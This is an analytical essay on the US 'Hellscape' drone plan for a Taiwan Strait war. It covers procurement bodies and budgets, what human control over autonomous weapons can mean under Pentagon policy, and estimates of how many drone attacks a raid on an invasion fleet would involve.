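# Human Control in American Drone Plans for a Taiwan Strait War

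## The American plans for filling the Taiwan Strait with drones

"Hellscape" is American commanders' name for a plan to stop or slow a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. The idea came in 2023 from US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that runs American military operations across the Pacific. Much of the plan is secret. The Pentagon has since set up three bodies in turn to buy the weapons: a programme called Replicator, then the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), and now an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start work by October 2027. By Replicator's first deadline, the Pentagon had fielded far fewer weapons than it had promised.

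The plan also raises a problem of human control. The weapons would attack ships carrying thousands of people, and Chinese forces would try to cut the operators' radio links to the weapons. Whether anyone could still choose the targets or call off a mistaken attack depends on how many weapons there are, how far they travel and how much of the fighting they do without human direction.

### Why Washington wants to buy time

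The Taiwan Strait, which separates Taiwan from mainland China, is about 170 km wide. The Chinese Communist Party regards Taiwan as part of China and reserves the right to take it by force. Its leader, Xi Jinping, has said he expects the army to be ready for an invasion by 2027. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interpret that year as an internal benchmark, not a date for war.

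In the wargames the American plans draw on, the war has three phases. China opens by blinding satellites, cutting networks and disrupting navigation signals, then fires thousands of missiles and bombs at Taiwan's aircraft, ships, launchers, radars and headquarters. In the second phase, the fleet crosses the strait. The large amphibious ships stay out of reach of many of Taiwan's coastal defences and send the troops over the last stretch in waves of small landing craft and helicopters. In the last phase, the troops break out from the beaches and fight their way to Taipei, while ships keep bringing them ammunition and fuel.

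The invader looks weakest during the crossing. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in a single trip. The Allies landed 156,115 in Normandy on the first day. China plans to make up some of the gap with civilian ships, which will complicate targeting for any weapon that has to tell one ship from another. Even so, the fleet would have to cross many times, and each trip would give the defenders another chance to attack it.

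Most of what the Americans would need for a long fight has to cross an ocean, and hellscape is supposed to give it time to arrive. Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy's 'Hellscape' in Detail* describes a delaying action in which drones hold up the first part of the invasion force while ships, submarines and aircraft move from the United States to bases around the Pacific.

The United States has long refused to say whether it would fight in a war over Taiwan. President Biden repeatedly promised to defend the island, and President Trump has been less clear. The 2026 National Defense Strategy does not mention Taiwan by name, but it commits American forces to a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off the Chinese coast with Taiwan in the middle.

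### Where the word came from, and what is secret

Admiral John Aquilino, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, appears to have coined "hellscape". Naval News reports that he coined it in August 2023 at a conference on new defence technology. Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, a note for the US Naval War College, also dates the command's first use of the word to that month. Pettyjohn and Campbell instead credit Aquilino's successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, and date the word to June 2024.

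Paparo made the word "hellscape" famous and gave it a purpose. In an interview with Josh Rogin of the *Washington Post* at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, he said he wanted to turn the Strait "into an unmanned hellscape" and make the invaders' lives "utterly miserable for a month", which would give him time for everything else. That would require enough weapons to last thirty days, rather than one large volley.

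Paparo said of the contents, "I can't tell you what's in it. But it's real and it's deliverable." The public knows the aim, the rough duration, the kinds of weapon and some of the purchases. Exactly how the plan would work in wartime remains classified, presumably including the details that matter most for human control, which are who approves an attack and at what stage.

Naval News has put together a rough outline of the plans from public programmes, and it introduces most of the terms. The main weapon is the *one-way attack drone*, which destroys itself in hitting its target. American forces already use one, the LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed drone that first saw combat against Iran in March 2026, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*. An *uncrewed surface vessel* is a boat with no one aboard that can carry sensors, launch other weapons or ram a ship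 with explosives. Ukraine has sunk large Russian warships with such boats in the Black Sea. An *uncrewed underwater vehicle* is the submarine equivalent. *Attritable* describes any system cheap enough that a commander can afford to lose it. Unlike a one-way attack drone, an attritable drone may well return and fly again.

In the sketch, these weapons converge on the invasion fleet from islands, from under the sea, and from mother ships well outside the First Island Chain. They would come in *salvos*, groups launched to arrive together. A warship carries a limited number of interceptors, the missiles it fires at incoming weapons, so each one it fires at a cheap drone leaves fewer for the weapons that follow. Other craft, spread over hundreds of miles, would only conduct surveillance and feed the results into one shared picture of the battle.

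That shared picture depends on communications by satellite, by high-flying drones and through Project Overmatch, the US Navy's effort to connect its sensors and weapons. *Jamming* disrupts such communications. A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone receives, so that the drone loses its operator's signal, the satellite signal (such as GPS) it uses to find its position, or both. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that China will jam both heavily, and want weapons that still work. Naval News expects drones to help American forces cope with the loss of GPS, but the attack it sketches depends on a working network.

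Easton reports that the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman publicly said Americans who advocate the concept "should prepare to burn in hell", and that the army's main newspaper dismissed the United States as a paper tiger. Many Chinese military experts nonetheless take the idea seriously. Their proposals for countering it include laser weapons on ships, attacks on American supply lines, and better electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

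### Replicator

At the conference where Aquilino spoke, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, that is, by August 2025. Hicks said the aim was to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its greater number of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), Pentagon officials were drawing on the example of Ukraine, which by some estimates was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month.

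The reasoning was that a military with its strength in a few expensive ships and aircraft gives the enemy a few valuable targets. If it spreads the same strength over thousands of cheap drones, the enemy has more to find and hit, and may have to spend an interceptor worth far more than the drone it destroys. Officials insisted that Replicator would supplement the expensive weapons, not replace them.

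The Pentagon has confirmed four of the systems by name: AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, or one-way weapon that can circle over an area before it strikes; Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones; and Performance Drone Works' C-100. Press reports add Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed underwater vehicle, and a drone interceptor from Fortem Technologies. The systems also include uncrewed boats, which the Pentagon has not named.

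The Pentagon also hired seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control. One official said the second batch of purchases would probably concentrate on software that lets the systems work together. In the extreme case, called *swarming*, drones coordinate with one another without a person directing each one. The Congressional Research Service thinks swarming would probably require further advances in artificial intelligence, communications, or both.

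Replicator missed its target of thousands of systems, and the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the summer of 2025. That figure comes from one former defence official, and the Congressional Research Service, which reports it, gives no count of its own and no later figure. Still, hundreds of systems seems too few for Paparo's month-long "hellscape". Even if the Pentagon had nine hundred, all in the Pacific and fit to fight, that would be thirty a day for thirty days against an entire invasion fleet and its escorts.

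Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned the House Armed Services Committee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting such a timetable, except in rare cases outside the normal budget rules. Funding was also modest. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million into the programme from other accounts in fiscal 2023, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.

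The choice of drones was also in doubt, and the Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation in July 2024. The Congressional Research Service lists as open questions whether the selected systems have the range for the Pacific and can cope with its weather, how many people it would take to operate thousands of drones, and whether the programme would comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

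In September 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin gave the programme a second task, defence against small enemy drones. His successor, Pete Hegseth, moved that task to a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, in August 2025. DAWG, which started up late in 2025, took over the rest.

### The $54 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, less than half of what the Pentagon had sought for Replicator the year before. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for nearly $54 billion, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. An official gave that outlet a figure of $53.6 billion, while Verkkouutiset reported $54.6 billion. Either figure is more than 230 times the previous year's budget and close to the $57.2 billion the administration sought for the entire Marine Corps.

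Not all of this money is for the Taiwan Strait. The official said the sum covers "all unmanned efforts", including training, maintenance and supporting equipment, and DAWG could take up to five years to spend it. Some of it would go to other theatres, since US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, plans to use DAWG's resources against drug traffickers. The best public clue to DAWG's own share of the work came from Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said at a hearing that a separate programme, Drone Dominance, would concentrate on the smallest drones, while DAWG would lead on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats. A fight in the Strait would call for the weapons assigned to DAWG.

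DAWG may not get the money. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the $53.6 billion is in a $350 billion package separate from the ordinary defence budget. Republicans hoped to pass that package through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve certain spending by simple majority. The largest drone budget in American history therefore depended on a party-line vote.

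Congress has not voted on the $350 billion package. In July 2026 the House of Representatives adopted a budget resolution that allowed its armed services committee only $60 billion in new spending, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate adopted no resolution. On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers from January. Republicans had disagreed over the size of the package before the election, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) judged its passage in the outgoing Congress increasingly unlikely. In November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called its passage an "open question", according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Judging by Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*, the package seemed to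 have reached a dead end by early December.

By then, Senate Republicans on the appropriations committee had offered much less through the regular budget. The committee's summary of their bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force. The $3 billion is about an eighteenth of the request, but some thirteen times DAWG's 2026 budget. The senators objected less to the drones than to the method of paying for them. In the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argue that manufacturers invest in new factories when they can count on orders every year, and that one-time funding doesn't give them that assurance.

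As of early December, DAWG had received no new money, and the funding on offer was much less than the very large sum requested. A stopgap law held the Pentagon to its 2026 spending levels until 11 December and barred it from starting new programmes or speeding up production. Because the plan depends on large numbers of drones, that restriction may do more damage than the dispute over total funding.

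### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's reorganisation for drone warfare has moved faster than its budget. In mid-2026 Hegseth put DAWG, the counter-drone task force and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, under one new office for uncrewed systems. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that on 30 September he told junior officers and enlisted troops at Quantico, Virginia, that he would create a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. The United States has eleven combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run its military operations, and it last added one in 2019, for space, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The new command would also have some powers that normally belong to the services, such as the Army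 and the Navy. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the command.

For now the command is a one-year project called Agincourt, after the English archers' victory over a larger French army in 1415. Owen West, the innovation unit's director, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, run it. Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule they issued on 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach "initial operational capability", the stage at which a new unit can begin to do its job, by 1 October 2027.

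Congress would have to pass a law to create a new combatant command. The Senate's defence policy bill includes a similar "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command", but the House and Senate had not agreed on a common text by mid-November. If no law passes, West and Strasiser suggest that the defence secretary delegate whatever powers he already has. They describe the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons in quantity, adapting them quickly and winning "the cost exchange", without mentioning who decides when those weapons fire.

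*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a Pentagon release reprinted by Newsroom America, says that Drone Dominance has delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for Operation Epic Fury, the Pentagon's campaign against Iran. If that is right, the Pentagon can now buy and ship small drones in the quantities that Replicator promised. But this does not show that it has weapons able to cross a long stretch of the Pacific and hit a moving ship.

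### Whether the idea suits Taiwan better

Pettyjohn and Campbell like the idea of a hellscape but think Taiwan should be planning it instead of the United States. Unless American troops are stationed on Taiwan, American drones have to come from much farther away than Taiwanese ones. Longer-range drones cost more, so the same money buys fewer of them, and it takes a great many drones to wear down a fleet's defences. The American version therefore loses much of what makes the concept attractive.

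Taiwan, by contrast, could launch from its own coast. The design that Pettyjohn and Campbell propose begins about 80 km from the shore, with long-range drones in the air, on the water and below it. Closer in, sea mines would slow the landing craft and push them into narrow lanes, where one-way attack drones could hit them. Over the last 5 km, short-range drones would attack ships that the defenders can see. The fire gets denser the closer the fleet comes, and the cheapest weapons do their work at the end. (How many drones it takes to stop a given number of ships is a calculation of its own.)

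The Americans could move their launchers closer to Taiwan. One of the attack boats in the Naval News account, the Muskie M18, fits inside a twenty-foot shipping container that a transport aircraft can carry, and American intelligence would probably see an invasion coming days or weeks ahead. Paparo also needs his drones only to cause a month's delay, whereas Pettyjohn and Campbell want theirs to let Taiwan defeat the landing without American help. But any launcher close enough to use cheap short-range drones would probably also be within reach of Chinese missiles in the opening strikes.

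Taiwan is not ready to take over the job either. Pettyjohn and Campbell concede that its drone makers face high costs because they have to avoid Chinese parts, that its training is inadequate, and that its forces lack a clear doctrine for using drones in large numbers. Geography favours Taiwan. The United States ought to have the advantage in industry and money, although Congress has not yet turned the request into a budget.

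The range problem makes human control easier in one way and harder in another. If the Americans can afford only a smaller number of expensive drones, each operator has fewer to look after. But while a drone that a Taiwanese soldier launches from the beach may have its target in plain view, one launched from hundreds of kilometres away has to keep a link through satellites or relay aircraft for the whole journey, or finish the trip without one. A longer flight also gives the ships more time to move and the enemy more time to jam the link.

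## Three things that human control can mean

When Pentagon officials promise that people will stay in control of a weapon, they could mean any of three things. An operator might look at each ship and approve the attack on it. Someone might watch a drone attack on its own, ready to call it off. Or a commander might decide before launch where, when and what the drone may attack, and have no contact with it after that. Jamming affects each kind of control differently, so it helps to give them separate names.

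### The three forms

*Approval of each target* means that a person chooses or confirms every target before the weapon attacks it. People often call this a "human in the loop". The Pentagon calls such weapons *semi-autonomous*. Once activated, they should engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The operator need not steer the weapon all the way to the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons puts some "fire and forget" missiles in this category because a person has identified the target.

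Under *supervision with a power to stop*, or "human on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a weapon that comes close to this, the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended American warships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, and much of the public explanation of that policy comes from him.

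With *limits set before launch*, a person fixes the area, the time and the kind of target, and the weapon acts alone inside those limits. Horowitz described such a loitering munition to Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. It flies to an area, turns on its sensor, compares whatever it finds with what its software has learned about, say, Russian tanks, and keeps searching until something matches. Nobody can recall it. Such weapons are usually called "human out of the loop", which describes the flight but leaves out the person who set the limits.

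The Pentagon defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The full definition, which the Mitchell Institute (2024) quotes, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. It therefore covers both supervision and limits set before launch. A sailor standing at the Phalanx's controls and a commander whose drone left hours ago are both using autonomous weapons, so the category is little guide to how much control either of them has.

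### One drone, from launch to impact

Suppose, in round numbers, that a one-way attack drone takes off 600 km from the invasion fleet and flies at 200 km/h, so it needs three hours to arrive. A landing ship making 15 knots covers more than 80 km in that time, about half the width of the Strait, so aiming at the spot where a satellite last detected it would not work. Somebody has to send the drone a new position on the way, or the drone has to search. If it finds a large ship 10 km ahead, it is three minutes from impact.

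If the operator must approve each target, the drone sends back a picture and waits. The operator sees the particular ship as it is at that moment, can check it against other reports, and has up to three minutes to approve the attack. After approving, the operator can still call the drone off in the last seconds if the link holds and the designers have allowed for it. If the operator is too busy to answer or a jammer has cut the link, the drone does not attack, and instead circles, turns away or ditches in the sea.

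The operator could also approve the target before launch, by picking out one ship in a satellite image. The drone then needs no link to the operator at the end of its flight. But by that point the operator's information about the ship is three hours old, and the drone has to find that ship among all the others. If it can only recognise the type, it may hit a different ship from the one the operator approved.

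Under supervision, the drone picks the ship itself, reports its choice and starts its attack. The operator has the same picture and the same three minutes as before, and can prevent the same mistakes, but the attack now goes ahead unless the operator stops it. If the operator is looking at another screen, or a jammer blocks the order to stop, the operator has no more control than someone who set limits three hours ago, although nobody decided that this should happen. Engineers can program the drone to break off whenever it loses its link, but then a jammer can stop the attack, just as it can when each target needs approval.

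Human control can mean that a commander sets limits before launch. The commander marks out a *kill box*, an area in which weapons may attack without further coordination. It might measure 20 km by 30 km and stay open for one hour, with large amphibious ships as the only permitted targets. The commander knows what intelligence reports said about the area at launch, such as which ships were heading there and whether fishing boats had cleared out. The drone switches on its sensor at the edge of the box, compares each ship with its list of permitted targets and attacks the first match. No one on the American side has seen that ship. If a ceasefire has begun since launch, or a ferry that resembles a landing ship has strayed into the box, the commander can intervene only if a link to the drone still works.

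Jamming the operator's link does nothing to stop this last attack, which is why it appeals to military planners.

### Why "human in the loop" is not the rule

The Pentagon's rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon, as Horowitz told reporters on the day of its release (Breaking Defense, 2023). It doesn't require a human in the loop either. Before the revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Horowitz confirms that his office deliberately left it out of the new version.

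The Pentagon has made such a promise for nuclear weapons. Its 2022 review of nuclear policy commits it to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

For other weapons, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it doesn't require them to control the weapon manually.

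Horowitz takes human control to mean that someone who answers for the result makes an informed decision before force is used. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses artificial intelligence to recognise its target where no signal gets through. He thinks people have exercised judgment because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired the missile, even though nobody can override it after launch.

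On that reading, the anti-ship drone could satisfy the directive under any of the three forms of control. The directive doesn't specify how long before impact the decision may come, how much the person must know about the particular ship, or whether anyone must be able to stop the attack. It does require a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator, but it sets no numerical limit on either the time or the area. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 text. It also noted that the word "human" had been removed from before "operator", though the directive defines an operator as a person, which limits the effect of that change.

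Horowitz prefers the looser wording because talk of loops suggests constant oversight, which armies don't have even over their existing weapons. A radar-homing missile fired by a pilot switches on its seeker after a certain distance and destroys the radar it finds. As he put it to Schneider, "maybe that radar is on top of a school", and by then no one can check. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks autonomy began with artificial intelligence, but it works less well for a kill box. The pilot believed a particular enemy radar was there, while the commander in the drone example has only named a type of ship and will never know which ones the drone passed over. Horowitz is also defending his own policy, and he wants the armed forces to field more autonomy.

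The directive covers how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, Horowitz told Schneider, while separate policy on the use of force, tied to treaty obligations, governs what people do with them. The directive therefore doesn't settle who makes the decisions in a battle, and commanders in a Taiwan war could receive much tighter orders than it requires. If such orders exist, they are not public.

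### What officials have promised

When Hicks launched Replicator, she promised that "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," according to The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* (2023). That promise is compatible with a kill box, because a commander can be responsible for sinking a ship they never saw. Asked whether Replicator's autonomous systems would be weapons, Hicks replied that autonomous systems and weapons were "not synonymous". Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes autonomous weapons, complained that this was "no place for strategic ambiguity".

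Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which was leading the work on Replicator, was more exact. DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024) reports that she told a conference in California that the policy requires human judgment in deploying the weapons, but not a human in the loop. At the same event Martin Lindsey, the science adviser to Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight the war, said that his side had to work out from the beginning how the Pentagon's guidelines on force fitted what Replicator was trying to do. He thought this might, in some cases, lead the Pentagon to reconsider which rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may use force) it was comfortable with.

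Admiral Paparo, who was then about to take over that command, told the conference that people must take more accountability the more offensive the operation, and may rely more on machines when defending lives. He said weapons should be controllable, reliable and "backed up by human oversight when it involves the taking of other human lives". This sounds like supervision, and is the closest anyone responsible for hellscape has come to promising supervision. But Paparo called this a "habit of mind" and did not explain what should happen when the link fails.

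Two years later Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, presented the admiral's position as a rule. "My boss tells us that in offensive weapons, there must be human agency," he said in Honolulu in March 2026, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026). He allowed "much more latitude" for weapons that defend against incoming fire. A drone that sinks a troopship is presumably an offensive weapon, even in a war to defend Taiwan, so the stricter standard should apply. But "human agency" could mean approving the target or only pressing the launch button.

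Stephenson said that nobody wants to unleash a swarm that goes after the wrong thing, and compared the necessary limits to the device that prevents a torpedo from circling back towards the submarine that fired it. Engineers build that device in beforehand, so the crew doesn't operate it during the attack. If this is the model for the drones, Indo-Pacific Command is thinking at least partly of limits set before launch.

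The clearest promise of human control came in June 2026, when an unnamed Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was answering questions about a document that suggests otherwise, a new edition of the joint targeting doctrine, which guides how American forces choose what to fire at. The Pentagon had approved it in April without announcing or publishing it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy.

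In a new chapter on the future, the doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This replaces approval with supervision. Another passage goes further, saying that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. The chapter calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the document doesn't supply any.

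Both could be true, because the official was describing the department's present practice and the chapter concerns the future. The word "operational" may also matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who advised the same part of the Pentagon, distinguish between the decision to start a military operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of a particular weapon on a target. Someone may be "in the loop" when officers draw up the target list but not when a drone dives at a ship. The phrase "completely autonomous" is also unclear. Horowitz and Kahn think that the Pentagon's public break with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 was partly a dispute over what "fully autonomous weapons" meant.

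But hellscape is a plan for a future war, so we can't learn much about it from a reassurance about present practice. The rules may also change. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by early September, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new version seems to have become public by early December.

### The argument under test

The case that the drone plans rely on impossible human control comes down to five premises:

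1. The American plans promise that people will approve each target or supervise the weapons, or the plans presuppose that people will do so.
2. In an invasion, attacks would come faster than people could approve or supervise them.
3. Jamming and other damage would often cut the links between the weapons and their operators.
4. Limits set before launch are not an adequate substitute for approval or supervision.
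5. Commanders would let weapons that have lost contact fire anyway.

If all five hold, American drones would attack crewed ships without the human control that the plans promise or depend on, and without an adequate replacement for it.

Overload or jamming alone could prevent an operator from approving an attack. An operator can have too many drones to watch even with a perfect link, or can lose the signal while controlling only one. If jamming turned out to be milder than most people expect, the fighting might still move too fast for operators to approve attacks.

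The premise about commanders matters because they could instead order drones that lose contact to hold their fire. That would preserve human control, but many of the drones would be useless just when Chinese jamming was working well, and Paparo might not get the month he wants. The premise about limits set before launch matters because, if such limits are good enough, it's hard to see what is wrong with letting a drone that has lost contact fire within them.

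### Do the plans promise or presuppose approval or supervision?

The public record only partly supports the premise about promises. Hicks and Kumar promised responsibility and judgment, which a kill box can satisfy. Paparo's talk of oversight and Stephenson's "human agency" suggest more, but neither man ruled out a drone that finishes its attack alone. Only the unnamed official who answered a reporter in June promised something close to approval. Horowitz plausibly explains such remarks by saying that senior people sometimes describe a requirement that doesn't exist, partly because "in the loop" means different things at headquarters and at the weapon.

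The evidence that the plans presuppose approval or supervision is even weaker. The best evidence is Naval News' sketch of the attack, which depends on a working network. But a network can relay ships' positions without anyone approving individual attacks, and the sketch is a journalist's reconstruction. Kumar's remarks suggest the opposite. She said that Indo-Pacific Command's concepts for using the weapons "may presume a level of autonomy that we need to build".

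Outside the Pentagon, some supporters of Replicator are more direct. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a Harvard report published while the programme was under way, argues that defending Taiwan requires weapons that can complete their missions without human control where communications are impossible. The report is advice and doesn't show what is in the classified plan.

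The hardware may not determine whether a human must approve attacks, either. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. If the Pentagon buys such drones for the Strait, it could plan in peacetime to require human approval, then drop the requirement in a war by changing an order and perhaps a software setting.

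The premise is partly true of what officials have told the public and probably false of the plans themselves, although nobody outside the Pentagon can check the classified version. That weakens the charge that the plans contradict themselves, but it doesn't make them acceptable. A commander who never promised to look at each ship can still sink the wrong one, and whether that is a serious risk depends mostly on how well limits set before launch would work. The Pentagon would also need to explain why its June statement, taken at face value, implies that a person would approve the attack on each ship, when Indo-Pacific Command has not publicly promised that.

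## How many attacks it takes to stop a crossing, and how fast

The second premise of the argument is that attacks would come faster than people could approve or supervise them. Testing it requires an estimate of the rate of attack, which depends on how many weapons it takes to hit a ship and how close together they arrive. Admiral Paparo has not said how many ships or weapons his month-long fight would involve. Pettyjohn and Campbell have published numbers for their Taiwanese version of hellscape, and the assumptions behind them. The numbers are rough, but anyone can change an assumption and recalculate.

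### The ships that would cross

The escorts are the easiest part of the fleet to count. Pettyjohn and Campbell measure their raid against the more than 140 major surface combatants (destroyers, frigates and similar warships) in China's entire navy. Some of those ships would be under repair or guarding other waters, and the landing force would travel in other vessels.

Shlapak and colleagues (2009), in *The Ultimate Roll of the Dice*, a chapter of a RAND Corporation study, counted at least 85 Chinese amphibious ships and expected about 100 within a few years. All 100 sailing together could carry about 31,000 troops and 600 armoured vehicles, which they treat as an upper bound. The newer estimate of 19,000 troops per trip is well below that, although China has since added larger ships. By 2015 the fleet included four Type 071 transport docks, large ships that carry hovercraft, according to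 Defense News' *RAND Says US Facing Tough Fight With China* (2015). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs* (2025) reports that China has since introduced more new amphibious assault ships.

Ferries and cargo ships would carry much of what follows the first troops. Their number depends on how many the Chinese government requisitions, so any total is a guess. They also need somewhere to unload, and China has been building barges that can serve as temporary piers. The Tribune reports in *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* (2026) that the barges would let the army land on beaches that planners had thought unsuitable. It also points out that the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) omits the barges because it covers events only up to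 the start of 2025. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect piers and merchant ships to be easy targets until Chinese troops control the beach and the ground around it, so most of the ferries would probably arrive after that.

Pettyjohn and Campbell call the shortage of landing craft a major Chinese weakness. They expect the craft to come in waves of about 20, because the suitable beaches are small. If the barges open up more beaches, several waves could land at once, and the defenders would have to attack all of them in the same few minutes.

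The ships would also arrive in waves. Shlapak and colleagues estimate that the trip from the nearest Chinese naval base would take about seven hours at 15 knots, a reasonable speed for ships in formation. Ships then have to wait their turn, unload and sail home, so few could start loading for a second trip until late in the first day. Most of the likely bases are about 250 nautical miles away, or nearly 17 hours each way at that speed.

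### Four layers of attack

Pettyjohn and Campbell divide the last 80 km into four layers.

| Layer | Distance from shore | Main weapons | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range one-way attack drones and decoys, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles, some anti-ship cruise missiles | The massed fleet, including escorts and large amphibious ships |
| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, many of them laid by drones; one-way attack drones with a range of 50 to 100 km | Landing craft that have left the protection of the larger ships |
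| Final run | 5 km to the shore | Small drones, short-range missiles, laser-guided rockets | Landing craft in waves of about 20 |
| Beach | The landing area | Mines, small drones, anti-tank missiles, armed ground vehicles | Craft while they unload, troops and vehicles |

The scheme builds on four rings from the same RAND study by Shlapak and colleagues: long-range missiles outermost, then mines, then short-range missiles, and finally fire on the beach. Pettyjohn and Campbell keep this layout and add thousands of cheap weapons, which means many more individual attacks.

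The operator's role changes with distance. In the outer layer, the defenders would know roughly where the fleet is and where it is heading, but Pettyjohn and Campbell don't expect them to have a precise track of each ship. The weapons would search with their own sensors and attack any ship they find. In the final run, an operator can pick out a landing craft on a screen, and software then keeps the drone on that spot even if a jammer cuts the link.

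### One raid, worked through

Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a single raid on the fleet in the outer layer would damage about ten ships. In the raid, Taiwan fires 100 one-way attack drones similar to Iran's Shahed and 50 Harpoons, American anti-ship cruise missiles. The Harpoons fly without satellite navigation or in-flight updates.

To get that figure, Pettyjohn and Campbell multiply four estimated chances for each type of weapon.

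| | Drone | Harpoon |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon works | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It gets through the defences and hits a ship | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No other weapon has already hit that ship | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The hit disables or sinks the ship | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ships damaged per weapon fired | 0.025 | 0.158 |
| Weapons fired | 100 | 50 |
| Ships damaged | 2.5 | 7.9 |

The drones therefore account for two or three of the ten ships, although they make up two-thirds of the raid. Damaging one ship takes either 40 drones or a little over six Harpoons, and the mixed raid averages about 15 weapons per ship. At that rate, damaging 70 ships, half of the major surface combatants, would take seven raids and 1,050 weapons. It would take 2,800 weapons using only drones, or about 440 using only Harpoons.

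The drones' lower price gives planners a reason to choose the larger number of attacks. *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), puts the price of a LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, at $35,000. Forty of them cost $1.4 million, about the price of a single Harpoon, while six Harpoons cost more than $8 million. On Pettyjohn and Campbell's assumptions, the forty drones do the same damage as the six Harpoons for about a sixth of the money, but with about six times as many attacks for someone to approve or supervise. The saving is probably smaller in practice. Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that the camera guidance common in Ukraine would work over open water, and they think the drones would need small radar seekers, which would add to the price.

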